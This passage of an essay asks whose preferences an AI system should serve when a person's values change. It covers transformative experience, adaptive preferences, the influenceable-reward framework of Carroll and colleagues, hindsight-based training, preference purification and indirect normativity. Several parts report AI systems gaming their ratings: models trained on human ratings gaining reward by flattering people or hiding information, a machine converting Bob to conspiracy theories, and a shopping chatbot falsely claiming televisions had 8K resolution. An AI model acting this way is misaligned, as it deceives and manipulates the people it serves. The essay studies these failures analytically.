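She should adopt if w is below 0.4. In this simple case, w is 1 if only her present preferences count, and 0 if only those of the life she would lead count.

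### Valuing what one has never experienced

All of these calculations need numbers for life as a parent, and the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that Clara can supply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out her argument. Some experiences are transformative in two ways. We learn from them what something is like, which we could not have known otherwise, and they change what we care about most. Parenthood is Paul's main example. How good parenthood would be for Clara depends largely on what it would be like for her. She can't know that beforehand, so she has no value to put into the calculation and can't choose rationally in the usual way.

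Some philosophers reply that people know more about parenthood in advance than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points to people who have looked after a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good enough imagination could use her experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Paul answers that if someone knows enough in advance, then becoming a parent is not transformative for her. This answer is consistent, but it makes Paul's conclusion depend on how many people know that much.

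Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa offer a reply that seems stronger. Suppose everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience they can't describe. It is rational to look, because we can know an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Clara could similarly rely on what parents say.

But parents don't all rate their lives the same. If 80% of people like Clara would rate their lives as parents at 0.9 and the rest at 0.2, the expected rating is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. With this figure in place of 0.9, she should adopt only if the weight of her present self is below about 0.17. The expected rating also depends on who counts as "like Clara". Sarah Moss describes a case in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she belongs to can't simply use the 50%.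 The same problem applies to a simulated Clara, because a language model's knowledge of parenthood comes from other people's accounts.

Paul also answers that Clara should choose authentically, which means deciding for herself what the experience is worth instead of relying on other people's reports. This is more persuasive as an objection to letting a machine choose for her than as a claim that nobody can estimate the value. It may be possible to forecast well how she would rate life as a parent, but the forecast wouldn't be her own judgement.

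### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew derives some limits on the weights from what the selves owe one another. Clara's decision affects her future selves, so she must give them some weight, though she may give her own values a bit more. She may also owe something to a past self. If she worked nights at twenty so that she could one day do research, gratitude might require her to count what she wanted then. Pettigrew admits that such duties still allow a wide range of weights. In Clara's case they rule out w = 1 but don't settle whether w should be 0.3 or 0.5, and whether she adopts depends on that choice.

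The scales of Clara's utilities at thirty and at forty are also no easier to compare than those of two different people. Suppose her feelings as a parent are stronger than we assumed, and we should multiply all her utilities as a parent by 1.5. Life as a parent then scores 1.35 instead of 0.9, and she should adopt if w is below 0.68 instead of 0.4. We could not learn from her choices between lotteries at either age whether to make that correction. The encyclopedia reports that Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but it leaves open whether any such comparison succeeds.

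Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as other people, although the difficulty was how to see them as oneself. R. A. Briggs proposes counting all the preferences a person actually has during her life, without favouring the present ones, and ignoring those she would have had in some other life. This avoids consulting selves who never exist. But Clara's actual preferences will depend on whether she adopts, and Bykvist objects that, under theories of this kind, she would need to know what she will choose before she could work out what she ought to choose.

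Clara could set the weights herself, but her answer might change as she does. At thirty, she might give her present self a weight of 0.6 and stay childless, but if she were asked as a parent, she might say that her thirty-year-old self should have had a weight of 0.2. Pettigrew raises the same problem for the idea that she should follow the preferences she would prefer to have, since those can change too. The designer could average the weights her different selves propose, but would then need to decide how much each proposal counts.

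## When the outcome being judged changes the person judging

A machine that can raise Clara's score by changing her tastes might get her to want less. Suppose she wants ten things and has four of them, so 40% of her wants are satisfied. A few years later she wants only four things and has three. Her satisfaction has risen to 75%, although she has one fewer thing than before.

### Learning to want less

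Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person formed it in response to what was available to her. Jon Elster's main example in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Since the fox no longer wants the grapes, a theory that measures his welfare by his preferences implies that he loses nothing by going without them. Elster objected to how the preference came about. The fox's taste changed, without his noticing, because he couldn't have the grapes and not because he had examined and rejected them.

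Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied this point to deprivation. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. He thought the widows had learned to expect less, not that they were healthier. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who had no reliable clean water and seemed to feel no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to. Before the programme, an accurate simulation of one of these women might have reported that little was wrong.

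But not every preference that has adapted to circumstances should be discounted. If Clara's research post falls through and she comes to love teaching, teaching may now be the better life for her. Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that we can tell which ones by the person's own appraisal of them. Elizabeth Barnes warned that people too easily dismiss what disabled people report about their own lives by calling their preferences adaptive.

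Bruckner's test works well for Clara but less well for the women Nussbaum describes, because their appraisal of their preferences may have adapted too. Even when an adapted preference is a good guide to what is good for someone now, that may not justify causing the adaptation. Clara may be right to love teaching after her bad luck, but if a machine had blocked her research career because a contented teacher was easier to produce, her love of teaching wouldn't justify that.

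### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical treatment of machines that can change the preferences by which people judge them. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a machine that acts step by step. It consists of

- states, the ways the world might be;
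- actions, the things the machine can do;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action;
- a reward function, which scores each step.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout.

The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process extends the standard Markov decision process by giving the person a cognitive state θ, which includes everything about her that affects her evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a will lead from world state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and she can score the same step differently depending on her cognitive state. Since θ includes beliefs and moods, a change in θ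 is not always a fundamental change in her preferences.

In one of their examples, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if it shows them, and returns to his old self if it does nothing.

| Who scores the step | Machine does nothing | Machine shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

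Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring.

| Preferences used | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracy theories three times |
|---|---|---|
| His initial ones, for every step | 30 | −300 |
| His current ones at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| His final ones, for every step | 30 | 300 |

No mixture of the two actions beats the better one in any row. So the machine should leave Bob alone by his initial preferences, and convert him by the other two standards. If there are only two steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0 by his current preferences at each step, compared with 20 for doing nothing. That standard then also favours leaving him alone, while his final preferences still favour converting him.

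The three standards recommend different things in a case adapted from Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he led it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would score each step at −10. One that follows his preferences at each step should leave him alone. One that follows his final preferences should keep him writing until the last moment and then let him stop, so that his old ambition returns and he looks back on the poetry with approval.

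The totals for Bob also assume that his two selves score on the same scale, which is as doubtful as it was for Clara at thirty and forty. If we divide the conspiracy theorist's numbers by ten, converting Bob is never worthwhile by his current preferences, however many steps there are, and by his final preferences it makes no difference. Carroll and colleagues add that the selves could compete by exaggerating. If Bob as he is now reported −1,000 to protect himself, the conspiracy theorist could respond with a larger number.

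### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

When a person's preferences change, scoring outcomes by their initial, current or final preferences gives three notions of what it would mean for a machine to serve that person. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such notions.

| Notion | Preferences that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
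| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores her objections from before the change |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Can hold her to them, or make her miserable for their sake |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had by then without the machine | Gives up on helping her improve them, and can still make her miserable |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, provided the machine doesn't alter how they develop | May permit little besides doing nothing |
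| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Misses later harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, each of which must find the policy at least as good as doing nothing | May permit little besides doing nothing |

A recommender system that learns from clicks comes close to maximizing real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is closer to maximizing final reward, because people rate a reply after it has had its effect on them. A model trained this way can get more reward by flattering people or hiding information from them.

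Initial reward can lock in a person's starting views, though it looks safe because it gives the machine no credit for pleasing a changed person. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the machine would keep him one, and would draw him back if he drifted away by chance. Natural shifts reward avoids some of this by following the preferences he would have developed without the machine. It doesn't help Derek, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry.

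A myopic machine, which plans only one step ahead, would leave Bob alone, because converting him brings a loss of 100 now and a gain only later. In another example, clickbait pleases a reader today but leaves her disillusioned with all later recommendations. A myopic machine shows her the clickbait, while one that plans far enough ahead doesn't. Shortening the period over which a machine plans therefore prevents unwanted influence in some cases and causes it in others.

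The cautious notions have the opposite fault. Under ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability), the present Bob can veto any conspiracy theories, since he scores each such step 110 lower than doing nothing. The conspiracy theorist scores doing nothing 200 lower than the alternative, but he gets no veto because doing nothing is the baseline. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for an assistant that someone already relies on every day.

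Still, the case against caution is weaker than the case against influence. Carroll and colleagues assess each notion on five examples and mark none of the results of constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD as undesirable. They object that a tutor or a therapist is useful because it changes people, and that a machine that isn't allowed to change them is of little use. That seems right, but their examples show the harm that influence can do much more clearly than the good that caution prevents.

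### Whether a ninth notion could work

Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that each of the eight notions can fail. The comparison covers only those eight, so it doesn't prove that every possible notion must fail, and they conclude only that a straightforward solution may not exist.

The paper does prove two narrower theorems. One concerns a person with two possible sets of preferences, where a single action can permanently switch her from one to the other. If her long-run average score would be higher after the switch than any she could get without it, and the machine plans far enough ahead, every policy that is best by real-time reward will switch her preferences. The other theorem shows that once we have chosen a notion, we can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies. So we can give a machine a definite goal even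 when preferences change, but the difficulty lies in choosing that goal.

A more general argument compares Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she is energetic. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. If we think the trainer should nudge Diana and the other machine should leave Bob alone, no rule based only on these numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

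This argument applies even to rules that nobody has proposed yet, so it is more general than the comparison of eight rules. But it depends on our judgements about Bob and Diana, and the numbers omit facts that might justify treating the two differently, such as that conspiracy theories mislead people and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could include every relevant fact in practice. Even a designer who did so would have to decide which facts make an influence acceptable.

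The formalism also cannot directly express what a person thinks of being changed. Clara might welcome new values that came from living abroad but resent the same values if they came from advertising. A notion that used such attitudes would be a natural ninth candidate. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a 2026 survey, describes another alternative, a framework by Klassen and colleagues that evaluates how satisfied several parties are over a whole course of events. If Clara's successive selves were the parties, a designer would still have to decide how to combine their satisfaction.

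### Judging with hindsight

A person whose preferences stay fixed may still misjudge an outcome because she has to predict it. A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is rating what she expects from her purchase, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by raising her expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences and showing them to the judge before asking for a rating.

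They tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase and supplied the ratings used in training. The method is a practical example of something close to the simulated Clara, since a simulated person judges a simulated outcome.

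The researchers compared those ratings with a measure of how well the customer had done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable option was available for $400 scored 0.8. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while this measure fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did.

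Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Average result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction with hindsight, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
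| How well the customer did, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants' immediate satisfaction barely differed between the two chatbots, although one served people much better. The method works because the chatbot's claims can influence what the customer buys but not the simulation's later report on the product. Overselling therefore no longer helps the chatbot, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. This is good evidence that a simulated judge can improve advice for real people when it is clear what they want. However, the participants were following assigned requirements, and a television that meets those requirements doesn't change what the buyer wants from a television.

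The theory behind the method assumes the same thing. It defines a person's utility as

U = Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ; θ),

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what she does, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Her preferences θ have no time subscript, because they never change. The limitations that Liang and colleagues list concern complicated chains of consequences, not changes in what a person values.

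A designer using the method to compare Clara's careers would show the simulated Clara ten years abroad and then ask her to rate them. Her rating is initial reward with better information if she judges those years by her present values, and final reward if she judges them as the person she would be afterwards. Hindsight stops a machine from gaining by misleading her about the future, but the machine could still gain by choosing a future that makes her easy to please. An accurate simulation of Bob's life as a conspiracy theorist, for example, would appal him now but delight him once he had become one.

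### Governing how preferences develop

A different approach accepts that machines will influence what people want and sets limits on how. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that such influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. In their proposal, a machine tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, subject to five conditions on how she changes:

- Inner coherence: her immediate wants, practical goals, sense of who she is and deeper values don't come into lasting conflict.
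- Reflective endorsement: judged by her preferences at the end, she doesn't much wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: her preferences don't move too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that her preferences depend on don't grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the machine is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

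The conditions can compensate for one another's weaknesses. If the machine made Bob a contented conspiracy theorist, it would pass reflective endorsement, which has the same weakness as final reward, but it would fail epistemic integrity because it had given him false beliefs. Clara's case is harder because she could move abroad, come to share her new colleagues' values and be glad of it at forty without acquiring any false beliefs. The verdict may then depend on bounded influence alone.

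Kanwal and Tran express that condition roughly as

Σ d(average θₜ with the machine, average θₜ under the baseline) ≤ B,

where d is a measure of distance, the sum runs over all time steps, and B is the amount of influence allowed. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how much Clara wants to live abroad, and under the baseline it would stay at 0.3. If the machine raises it to 0.4 and it stays there, each month adds 0.1 to the sum. With B = 1, the influence is acceptable for ten months and unacceptable in the eleventh, although nothing about Clara has changed in between. A brief infatuation that raises the number to 0.9 for one month adds only 0.6. They also cap the distance at any one step, which could rule out the infatuation but doesn't help with the small lasting change. A better formula might fix this, and they present theirs only as a sketch, without experiments.

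Choosing the standard is a deeper difficulty. Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the limits and the measure of factual error, and say that their conditions are "not uniquely correct". The baseline might be minimal intervention for many systems and a human tutor for a teaching system. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. The programme that made the women in Nussbaum's example angry about their water probably changed their preferences a good deal and made them less satisfied. Anyone who approves of it has to judge that the women's earlier contentment was a poor standard.

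A company that earns money from Clara's attention is badly placed to make such judgements about her. Public institutions already make some of them, when schools teach tolerance or health services try to make people want to stop smoking, and citizens can at least argue about the standards. Clara could also set some limits herself, such as letting the machine inform her about life abroad but not flatter her. These limits would partly protect her from manipulation, but they would also give her present self authority over her later selves, and a person who has learned to expect little may not ask for much protection.

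## Correcting preferences for mistakes and lack of reflection

Clara's answers can depend on wording, mood and what she has learned to expect. They may be only flawed evidence of better-defined preferences, which she would report if she made no mistakes or had enough time to think. These corrected preferences might satisfy the assumptions that her actual answers violate. A designer could look for them by correcting her errors himself, or by letting Clara, or a simulation of her, reflect until she has corrected herself.

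### Taking the errors out of someone's choices

Many behavioural economists try to remove errors from people's preferences, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. When someone's choices are inconsistent, the economist treats some of them as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen with undistorted reasoning, and measures their welfare by that. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made it popular in *Nudge* (2008). They want to make people better off by their own standards, and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

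Some preferences are easy to correct. Households sometimes buy energy from an expensive supplier because the tariffs are hard to compare. The energy is the same whoever sells it, so we can safely assume that they would rather pay less. But as Infante and colleagues point out, we can rank these options by price without asking anyone. It is harder to correct how people value a coffee mug. In one experiment, students who had just received a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but we can't tell from them which is the mistake.

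The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a way to correct such answers by calculation. They imagined a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on. The doctor first fits a model of how people actually choose, in which they can misweigh probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. He then keeps the patient's estimated utilities, but replaces her probability weights and her aversion to losses with the values that expected utility theory implies.

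For Clara, this could change the decision. Her utility of 0.7 for the teaching post came from her indifference at a 70% chance of the research post. Suppose her other answers suggest that she treats a 70% chance as if it were 55%. The corrected utility is then

u(B) = 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55.

If Clara has a 60% chance of getting the research post, an optimiser using 0.7 accepts the teaching post for her, and one using 0.55 turns it down. The correction is right only if her caution was a mistake, and she might say that she gave the risk the weight she intended. The method assumes that expected utility theory is the correct standard. Even Hausman, who defends purification, rejects this version as question-begging.

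### The diner and the flawless reasoner

Infante and colleagues test purification on an imaginary diner called Joe. He takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the cafeteria counter. The manager wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's real preference. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, she has to ask what Joe would choose with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Infante and colleagues call this version of Joe SuperReasoner. He is the same as Joe in every other respect, including his feelings.

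SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He also knows that a dish's place on the counter doesn't affect its value, so he can't judge the cake better when it is at the front and worse when it isn't. But he still has to weigh health against pleasure, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that correct reasoning must always produce an answer. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner has no preference between the dishes, though he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. If he takes that one, his choices depend on the display just as Joe's do, even though his reasoning contains no error to correct.

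If we insist that a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference to fill the gap. The manager could not discover what he would invent, and it is hard to see why an arbitrary decision by an imaginary person should count as Joe's own preference.

Infante and colleagues conclude that economists who purify preferences treat people as though each had a rational agent, with a complete and consistent ranking, inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. Nobody has described how this agent thinks. Psychologists can explain both of Joe's choices by what catches his attention, and labeling one pattern of attention "correct" doesn't improve their explanation.

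Hausman replied that nobody has an inner rational agent and that purification doesn't require one. He describes a diner who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can tell from these facts about the man's actual psychology that he would prefer the fruit if he were free of flaws.

In their rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues fill in Joe's story. He cares about his health, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. In front of the mirror, he looks at his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he weighs the same considerations and prefers the cake, and if he had brought too little money for it, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Anyone who thinks Joe is right at the mirror must assume that he could have weighed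 things correctly in the cafeteria but failed to. Infante and colleagues mean no more than this assumed ability when they refer to an inner rational agent. Asking Joe which is his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is standing.

The rejoinder works for this Joe but not for every diner. If a man regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, when he pays and while he is eating it, his regret doesn't depend on the context, and Hausman's inference looks sound. A designer can check for this by asking in several settings. Clara, who has thought about her two posts for weeks and prefers neither, is more like Joe than like this man.

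### Repairing a set of attitudes

Later defenders of purification rely on structural rationality and make no claim about an inner process. Structural rationality concerns how well a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however he came to have them. John Broome has worked out many of its requirements. One is that if a person intends an end and believes that some act is both necessary for it and up to him, he also intends the act. On this account, Joe's purified preferences are those he would have if he met all such requirements and his attitudes otherwise stayed as close as possible to his actual ones.

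Hausman's diner intends to stay healthy, believes he must choose the fruit to do so, and knows the choice is his, yet he intends to take the cake. If he intended to take the fruit instead, his attitudes would be consistent.

The man's attitudes would fit together equally well if he took the cake and stopped intending to stay healthy. Either repair changes one attitude, so neither is obviously closer to the man as he is. The defenders choose between them using the common knowledge that health is usually good for people. They can do this because they treat preferences as evidence of what is good for someone, and don't claim that satisfying preferences is what makes a person's life go well. If the man's attitudes were in order and he still preferred cake, they would normally trust his preference over the general rule.

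This approach seems reasonable for a doctor or a cafeteria manager. It helps the designer less with Clara, because no common knowledge favours research careers over teaching careers. Her attitudes also may not need correcting. Unless structural rationality requires a complete ranking, the closest well-ordered version of Clara could be Clara as she is now, with no preference between the posts.

Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, suggests another reason why there may be no complete ranking to recover. She argues that the mental states behind people's choices are often evaluations of particular aspects of the options rather than of the options as a whole. Joe, for example, may have a view about health and a view about cake but no overall view about which lunch is better.

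### Many preferences behind the same behaviour

Even if Joe does have a definite preference, nobody can work it out from his behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases, turns the reward function into his policy π:

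p(R) = π.

They assume the machine already has the person's whole policy. It can predict everything he would do, so it has nothing more to learn by watching him. It still has to find out which p and R produced the policy.

In Joe's case there are two options, and his policy is to take the dish at the front. At least five explanations fit.

| What Joe wants | How he chooses | What a helper should bring him |
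|---|---|---|
| The front dish, whatever it is | Always gets what he wants most | The front dish |
| The back dish, whatever it is | Always gets what he wants least | The back dish |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the front dish out of habit | Either |
| Fruit | Takes the front dish even if he wants the other | Fruit |
| Cake | Takes the front dish even if he wants the other | Cake |

Watching Joe at lunch for another year would not help, because every row predicts the same lunches. Asking him doesn't solve the problem by itself, since his answers are also behaviour. If Joe reliably acts against his own wishes, wanting the cake might lead him to say that he wishes he had taken the fruit.

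Any reward function fits any policy, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless. So a machine that assumes nothing about the planner can't protect itself against serious mistakes. Whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They argue that this doesn't help:

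1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can compute the policy by applying one to the other. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a useless pair from it with a few more lines of code, for example by giving the person no wants at all and a planner that just follows the policy.
3. So the useless pairs are among the simplest that fit.

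Simplicity also fails to separate a person's preferences from their exact opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A man who wants to be healthy and pursues it imperfectly is about as simple to describe as a man who wants to be ill but plans in a way that works against that goal. Turning a program for the first man into one for the second takes two minus signs, one on his preferences and one on his planning, and these barely lengthen the program.

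These results require a programming language in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the useless ones. They argue that a reasonable pair would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to derive such a pair from behaviour.

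Critics object that the same reasoning would stop physicists from discovering the laws of nature, because we could also describe the universe as an empty beginning followed by a "law" that lists every event in history. They add that human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated pair might still be the shortest way to produce it. Those are good objections to the conjecture. They are weaker against the result about opposites, because which of the two planners is slightly shorter to write can depend on the programming language, and that is a strange basis for deciding whether a man wants to be well. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because any row of Joe's table is enough to predict what he does, but someone who wants to help him has to know which dish to bring.

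To choose a row, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. If we assume that people don't care about a dish's position for its own sake, we can rule out the first two rows. If we assume that people generally want something from their lunch, we can rule out the habit. To decide between fruit and cake, we need a further assumption, for example that Joe's regrets when calm express what he wants better than his choices when hungry. Hausman would accept that assumption about his diner, but Infante and colleagues would reject it for theirs. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and largely share them, which may be why the problem is easy to overlook.

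Looking inside a person's head might reveal some of what her behaviour can't. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he has been betting confidently, and she calls rather than folds. She may want his money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win, or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that she calls when her cards make winning likely, or that she calls when Bob's manner makes it unlikely. But we would first have to know which quantity in her head represents her chance of winning. If we simulate a person, Clara, with a language model, the model might also reproduce her choices by a procedure quite unlike hers, and looking inside it would then reveal little about what she wants.

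### Centuries of reflection

A designer who doesn't want to decide what counts as a mistake could leave that to Clara, after as much thought as she needs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this way of setting a machine's goal indirect normativity. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a definition that, applied to Clara, reads

U(w) = how good Clara would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

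In 2012, Christiano tried to define "idealised process of reflection" precisely enough for a machine. His construction, mentioned above as an early version of the simulated judge, has three steps.

1. Write down a mathematical model of one person's brain, complete enough to determine how she would respond to any input.
2. Specify, just as precisely, an environment in which this modelled person can deliberate. She has centuries if she wants them, and a computer of practically unlimited power with which to study, test ideas and consult copies of herself.
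3. Let whatever she finally produces define the utility that the machine is to maximise.

Nobody has to run this simulation, because the steps define a quantity, as "the trillionth digit of pi" does, and a machine can reason about a quantity without computing it. The machine might be unable to work out what Clara would conclude after 300 years, but it could predict with fair confidence that she would not want everyone dead and would want it to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

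The construction avoids the problem with planners and reward functions because the model has to reproduce only the person's behaviour, so nobody needs to separate her wants from her biases. But the designer still makes the normative assumption that what she does in this one very unusual situation expresses what she wants. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on the proposal, notes that the construction also assumes consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes. The essay suggests that people may favour this view here because it is the easiest kind of ethics to teach a computer. If Clara thinks that she should keep a promise even when breaking it would lead to a better world, she would have to express that as a score for worlds. There is also a practical danger that a machine could become powerful before it could reason well about such an abstract definition.

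### Extrapolating less, or only where people agree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred gives him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. An AI would work out these wishes for humanity as a whole and act only where they largely agree.

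Yudkowsky's process can leave a question undecided, unlike Christiano's, which has to end with a definite output. If some reasonable ways of extrapolating Clara favour the research post and others the teaching post, the machine has no instruction about her career. Leaving the question undecided is an advantage if she really has no preference. But someone has to specify how much agreement is enough and what the machine should do when there is too little, since doing nothing also has consequences.

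Armstrong took nearly the opposite approach in a 2019 research agenda on synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function. He starts from partial preferences, the comparisons a person makes in her head between imagined situations that differ in a limited way. This fits Thoma's view of what lies behind people's choices. The machine would collect many partial preferences, weight them by how strongly the person holds them, adjust the weights to respect her preferences about her own preferences, and combine them into a utility function. It could ask her hypothetical questions, but only short ones, so that the questions don't change her much.

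Suppose Clara's wish to make discoveries gives the research post 5 points, her wish to be near her family gives the teaching post 4, and her guilt about leaving her colleagues gives the teaching post 2 more. The teaching post leads 6 to 5. But Clara wishes guilt had less influence on her. If the machine ignores her guilt, the research post leads 5 to 4, and if it halves the points for guilt, the posts tie. Armstrong accepts that several ways of combining preferences would be adequate and doesn't look for a single correct one. This is sensible if the goal is to avoid disasters, but it is less satisfying for Clara, because where she lives depends on the designer's rule for handling her guilt.

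### Whether the reflecting person is a good judge

Philosophers have long discussed the view that what is good for a person is what she would want with full information. Bykvist replied that a fully informed person's wants still depend on her character. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that a judge must know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them properly, and that a description may not be enough. He also argued that some lives depend on ignorance. A woman in a closed religious community may never have thought of living differently, and nobody who remembers a hundred other lives can experience hers as she does.

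The judge could live the lives one after another, but each would then affect how she experienced the next. She could instead forget each life before beginning another and recover all her memories at the end. But it is unclear whether someone who suddenly remembers a hundred lives would have a single settled view of them, or a wise one. Sobel also worries that such a judge would see her ordinary self as we might see a future self with severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

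Defenders of the construction can reply that Sobel is criticising a theory of what a good life consists in, and that a machine's goal doesn't have to be a theory of that kind. The reflecting Clara could interview copies of herself who had lived the different lives, without holding all their memories at once, and she could favour cautious outcomes where they disagreed. This is a fair answer to most of Sobel's objections but not to the last one, because a judge who held ordinary lives in contempt would fail even Christiano's modest standard. The designer could ask the reflecting Clara what she would want if she were about to become her ordinary self again, as the philosopher Peter Railton's version of the theory suggests, but her answer would still depend on how much she cared about that self.

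Her conclusions may also depend on the order she considers things in. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, gave the usual inconsistent answers to Allais's problem. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes for a hundred lottery tickets. Within each pair, both gambles paid the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only the first 11 tickets could matter, and on those the two pairs were identical. Savage changed one of his answers, although he still felt drawn to the original ones. He seems to have corrected himself by a principle he accepted, but Armstrong and Mindermann report that Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found people disagreed about the rational answer to this problem, and that some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

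If Clara sees Savage's tickets first, she may adopt his principle and explain away every later counterexample, whereas she may never adopt it if she sees the counterexamples first. One reply is to show many copies of her the arguments in different orders and keep only what they agree on, as in Yudkowsky's proposal. Another is to let the deliberation continue until it converges, but convergence is weak evidence of success because people can reach a stable view by refusing to think further. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that moral views depend heavily on the status games people are playing, and that some of these games make people want to freeze their views. Clara might still have that wish in the simulation.

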